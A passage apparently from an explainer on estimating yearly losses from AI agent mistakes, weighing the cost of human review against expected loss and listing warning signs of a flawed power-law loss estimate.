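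The comparison leaves out the cost of the controls. Xu and colleagues assume that each review at a software company costs $80. At that price, reviewing 18.8% of a million tasks would cost about $15 million a year, far more than the example company's expected loss of $2 million. Reviewing only the few actions that could cause a large loss would be much cheaper, but the company has to identify them beforehand. Tight permissions can also make agents less useful. The table also excludes harm to other people unless the company has to pay for it.

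### Signs of a bad estimate

A reviewer can find many mistakes without repeating the whole analysis. The following are reasons to question an estimate:

- It fell mainly because the agents made fewer minor errors, without evidence that serious events became rarer.
- The tail index has no stated source, or it comes from a handful of the company's own losses.
- Doubling the rate of serious events doubles the single-loss estimate, even though the analyst claims to use a tail index of 1.5. The increase should be about 59%.
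- Moving the threshold from $100,000 to $200,000 changes the result a lot. Either there are too few losses or the power law doesn't hold at that level.
- The number of events includes trivial errors, but the severity distribution comes only from larger losses.
- Several of the largest losses share a date, a software update or a model provider, yet the analyst counts them separately.
- The cap comes from the agents' instructions or from a limit on single actions, rather than from everything their credentials allow.
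- The estimate gives full credit for backups that nobody has tried to restore after the kind of mistake they are supposed to fix.
- The records come from an older model or from agents with narrower permissions.
- A year without serious losses appears as a rate of zero.
- The result is a single figure such as $6.48 million, with no range and no second tail index.
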